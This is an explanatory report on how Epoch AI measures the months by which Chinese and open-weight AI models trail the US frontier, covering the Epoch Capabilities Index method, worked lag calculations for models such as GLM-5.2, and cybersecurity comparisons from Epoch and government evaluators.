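**Different subject matter** is harder to rule out as an explanation. The public tests include a lot of factual knowledge, school mathematics and ordinary programming, while several of the private ones test unfamiliar reasoning. If Chinese models are weaker at such reasoning, the gap will be larger on private tests even if nobody has trained on a test. The maintainers found the largest gap in reasoning, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks were private, so they could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of keeping the questions private. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase also suggests that both affect the scores.

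Self-reported scores could make the gap on public tests look smaller than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, outside evaluators ran the closed models, while developers reported most of the scores for open-weight models. Most GSM8K and MMLU scores also came from developers. The three public tests that Epoch ran itself do not have this problem.

Both figures are uncertain because each benchmark has only about six or seven data points, and one strong release can supply several of them, as R1 did. The small sample doesn't push the figures in a particular direction, but the choice of models tested does. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore get more chances to cross early, which makes the gap look too large.

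Most of these biases enlarge the private gap, so the true gap may be below 8 to 10 months. The seven-month lags on FrontierMath and the furniture test also suggest a smaller gap, though they are still longer than the 4 to 6 months on public tests. Training towards public tests probably explains part of the difference, but the data can't show how much. A better check would give the same models public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, through the same host.

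The maintainers suspected that the gap was even larger on real work, though they called this speculation. They argued that developers of all kinds train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, but that the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

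## How many months behind the US frontier does Epoch place Chinese models?

Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind US ones between 2023 and 2025. It estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models, three to four months, largely because in those estimates it counts a model as having caught up unless it is clearly worse. Under a stricter rule, the open-weight lag for early 2026 was six months. All these figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that Epoch calculates from dozens of benchmarks.

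### How the index works

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because the leading models eventually get nearly everything on it right. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but the index is Epoch's own product.

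The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The result is an S-shaped curve. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0%, one exactly at that level scores 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%.

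The slope sets how steeply the curve rises in the middle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For the bottom right figure, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) is 0.966, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72. By the same formula, a model 8 points higher, at 158, should score 73% on WeirdML and 93% on ARC-AGI.

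A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This works because some models took the same tests. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's results show how much harder the second test is, so the program can compare A with C.

The fit produces only relative positions, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little less than a month of progress.

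### Self-reported scores in the index

As of September 2026, the scores for 14 of the index's 59 benchmarks come from developers' reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says Epoch added these benchmarks, most of them older, to cover a wider range of difficulty. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. To offset this, it relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards, which include a model's score whether it is good or bad.

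The S-shaped curve also limits the effect of self-reported scores. On most of the 14 tests, current models all score near the top, where the curve is almost flat. So an inflated score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, could hardly change the ECI score of a Chinese model from 2026. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

Training a model towards public tests can still raise its ECI score, even where Epoch ran the benchmark itself.

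### The published estimates

| Comparison | Period | When a model counts as caught up | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | 2023 to December 2025 | Its score is at most one point lower | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Its score is not significantly lower | 3.5 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Its score is not significantly lower | 4 months |
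| Open-weight and closed models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Its score is strictly higher | 6 months |

For the first estimate, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and found the last day when the leading US model was no more than one point better. The lag is the time between those two days. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops. The average over all days is therefore longer than the typical lag of a new Chinese model on its release day.

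No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it. At the end of 2025, none had surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

### A worked example

GLM-5.2 shows how the rules apply to one model. The scores come from a table Epoch AI published in summer 2026.

| Model | Country | Release date | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9 to 160.4 |
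| GPT-5.2 Pro | US | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.2 to 161.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6 to 158.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | US | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | 150.8 to 160.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0 to 159.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.7 points ahead of GLM-5.2, so they count as equal under the one-point rule. GPT-5.2 Pro is 2 points ahead, so by that rule the US frontier passed GLM-5.2's level on 11 December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out 187 days later, a lag of about six months. Under the strict rule, Gemini 3 Pro counts as better, so the lag starts on 18 November and is 210 days, or about seven months.

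The confidence intervals are wide. With the US scores held fixed, the one-point rule would put GLM-5.2 about eight months behind if its true score were at the bottom of its interval, and less than two months behind if it were at the top.

That range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because a lag depends only on the differences between models' scores, and some of the error shifts those scores together. The intervals for GLM-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro all extend about 7 points above the score, which suggests that recent models share this kind of error.

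A model's score also changes when Epoch adds data and refits the index. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, about 2 points behind o3. By the summer of 2026, it scored 146.6, only half a point behind. Under the one-point rule, V3.2 was seven and a half months behind the frontier on its release date according to the older scores, but less than six months behind according to the newer ones.

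Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. According to thezvi, K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. That suggests K3 was about as good as expected from past Chinese progress, despite the strong results in Moonshot's launch table.

### Why the estimates differ

The matching rule makes the biggest difference. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used bootstrapping: it made many alternative datasets by drawing scores at random, with repeats, from the full collection, then fitted the index to each one. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these fits, even if it was behind in all the others.

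Under this rule, a model with few benchmark results has a more uncertain score, so it comes out ahead more often by luck and its lag looks shorter. The strict rule can overstate the lag, as it did with GLM-5.2, by adding a month for a difference of less than a point.

The gap in points is a useful check because it does not depend on either rule. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average from January to May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to rise by 8 points, which is much closer to the six-month estimate than to the four-month one.

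This check assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch says it should, at least in theory. The essay *General capability* disputes this, arguing that neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons really measure AI capability, and that the two graphs show essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. The objection matters less for lags in months, because under the strict rule a lag depends only on which models rank higher and when they came out. Stretching part of the scale would not change it.

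The estimates also cover different models. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but American, so they shorten the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The open-weight lag was therefore zero for about seven weeks. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, a leading Chinese model at the time, was 4.5 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

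By 2026, Epoch's estimate for open-weight models was in practice an estimate for Chinese open-weight models, because DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the highest scores of any open-weight models for most of January to May.

Closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max have the opposite effect, because they count only in the comparison between countries. When Qwen3.7-Max came out, it was about five months behind under the one-point rule, while Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model, was six months behind. A month later, Qwen3.7-Max was still half a point ahead of the new GLM-5.2, but both had the same lag because GPT-5.2 Pro was the first US model to score more than a point above either one.

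The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The earlier estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch also calculated it differently, by averaging over score levels instead of days. Epoch thought the gap at the time looked larger than it was, because some new open-weight models did not yet have enough results for a score.

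### Cybersecurity

Epoch has also built a cybersecurity version of the index, starting from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can exploit software flaws. In October 2026, Epoch reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Chinese models had done better on some individual tests. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on ExploitBench. These results do not contradict Epoch's, since a model can lead on one test and trail on most others.

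The cybersecurity index uses a slightly different method from the main index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch first fits the main and cybersecurity benchmarks together. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cybersecurity scores alone. Epoch warns that indexes of this kind are not suitable for measuring long-term progress within a field, so the result is better read as a snapshot than as part of a trend.

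The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the gap, using its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

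AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and that it could not predict from its results how soon open-weight models would match them. Epoch may have found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 because of those advances, or just because its tests differed from AISI's.

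The US government's CAISI also found a gap, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch gives two reasons why its 2026 estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index includes many public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, while the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's data list one such system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without an ECI score.

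Unreleased models affect the estimate only if US developers hold theirs back longer than Chinese ones do. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The release dates are six months apart, but the Chinese company was eight months behind. If both companies had waited three months, the release dates would give the correct lag.

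Some evidence suggests that US developers wait longer to release models. Axios reported in August 2026 that some US laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese laboratories pressed ahead. Epoch has not estimated how many months this would add to the gap.
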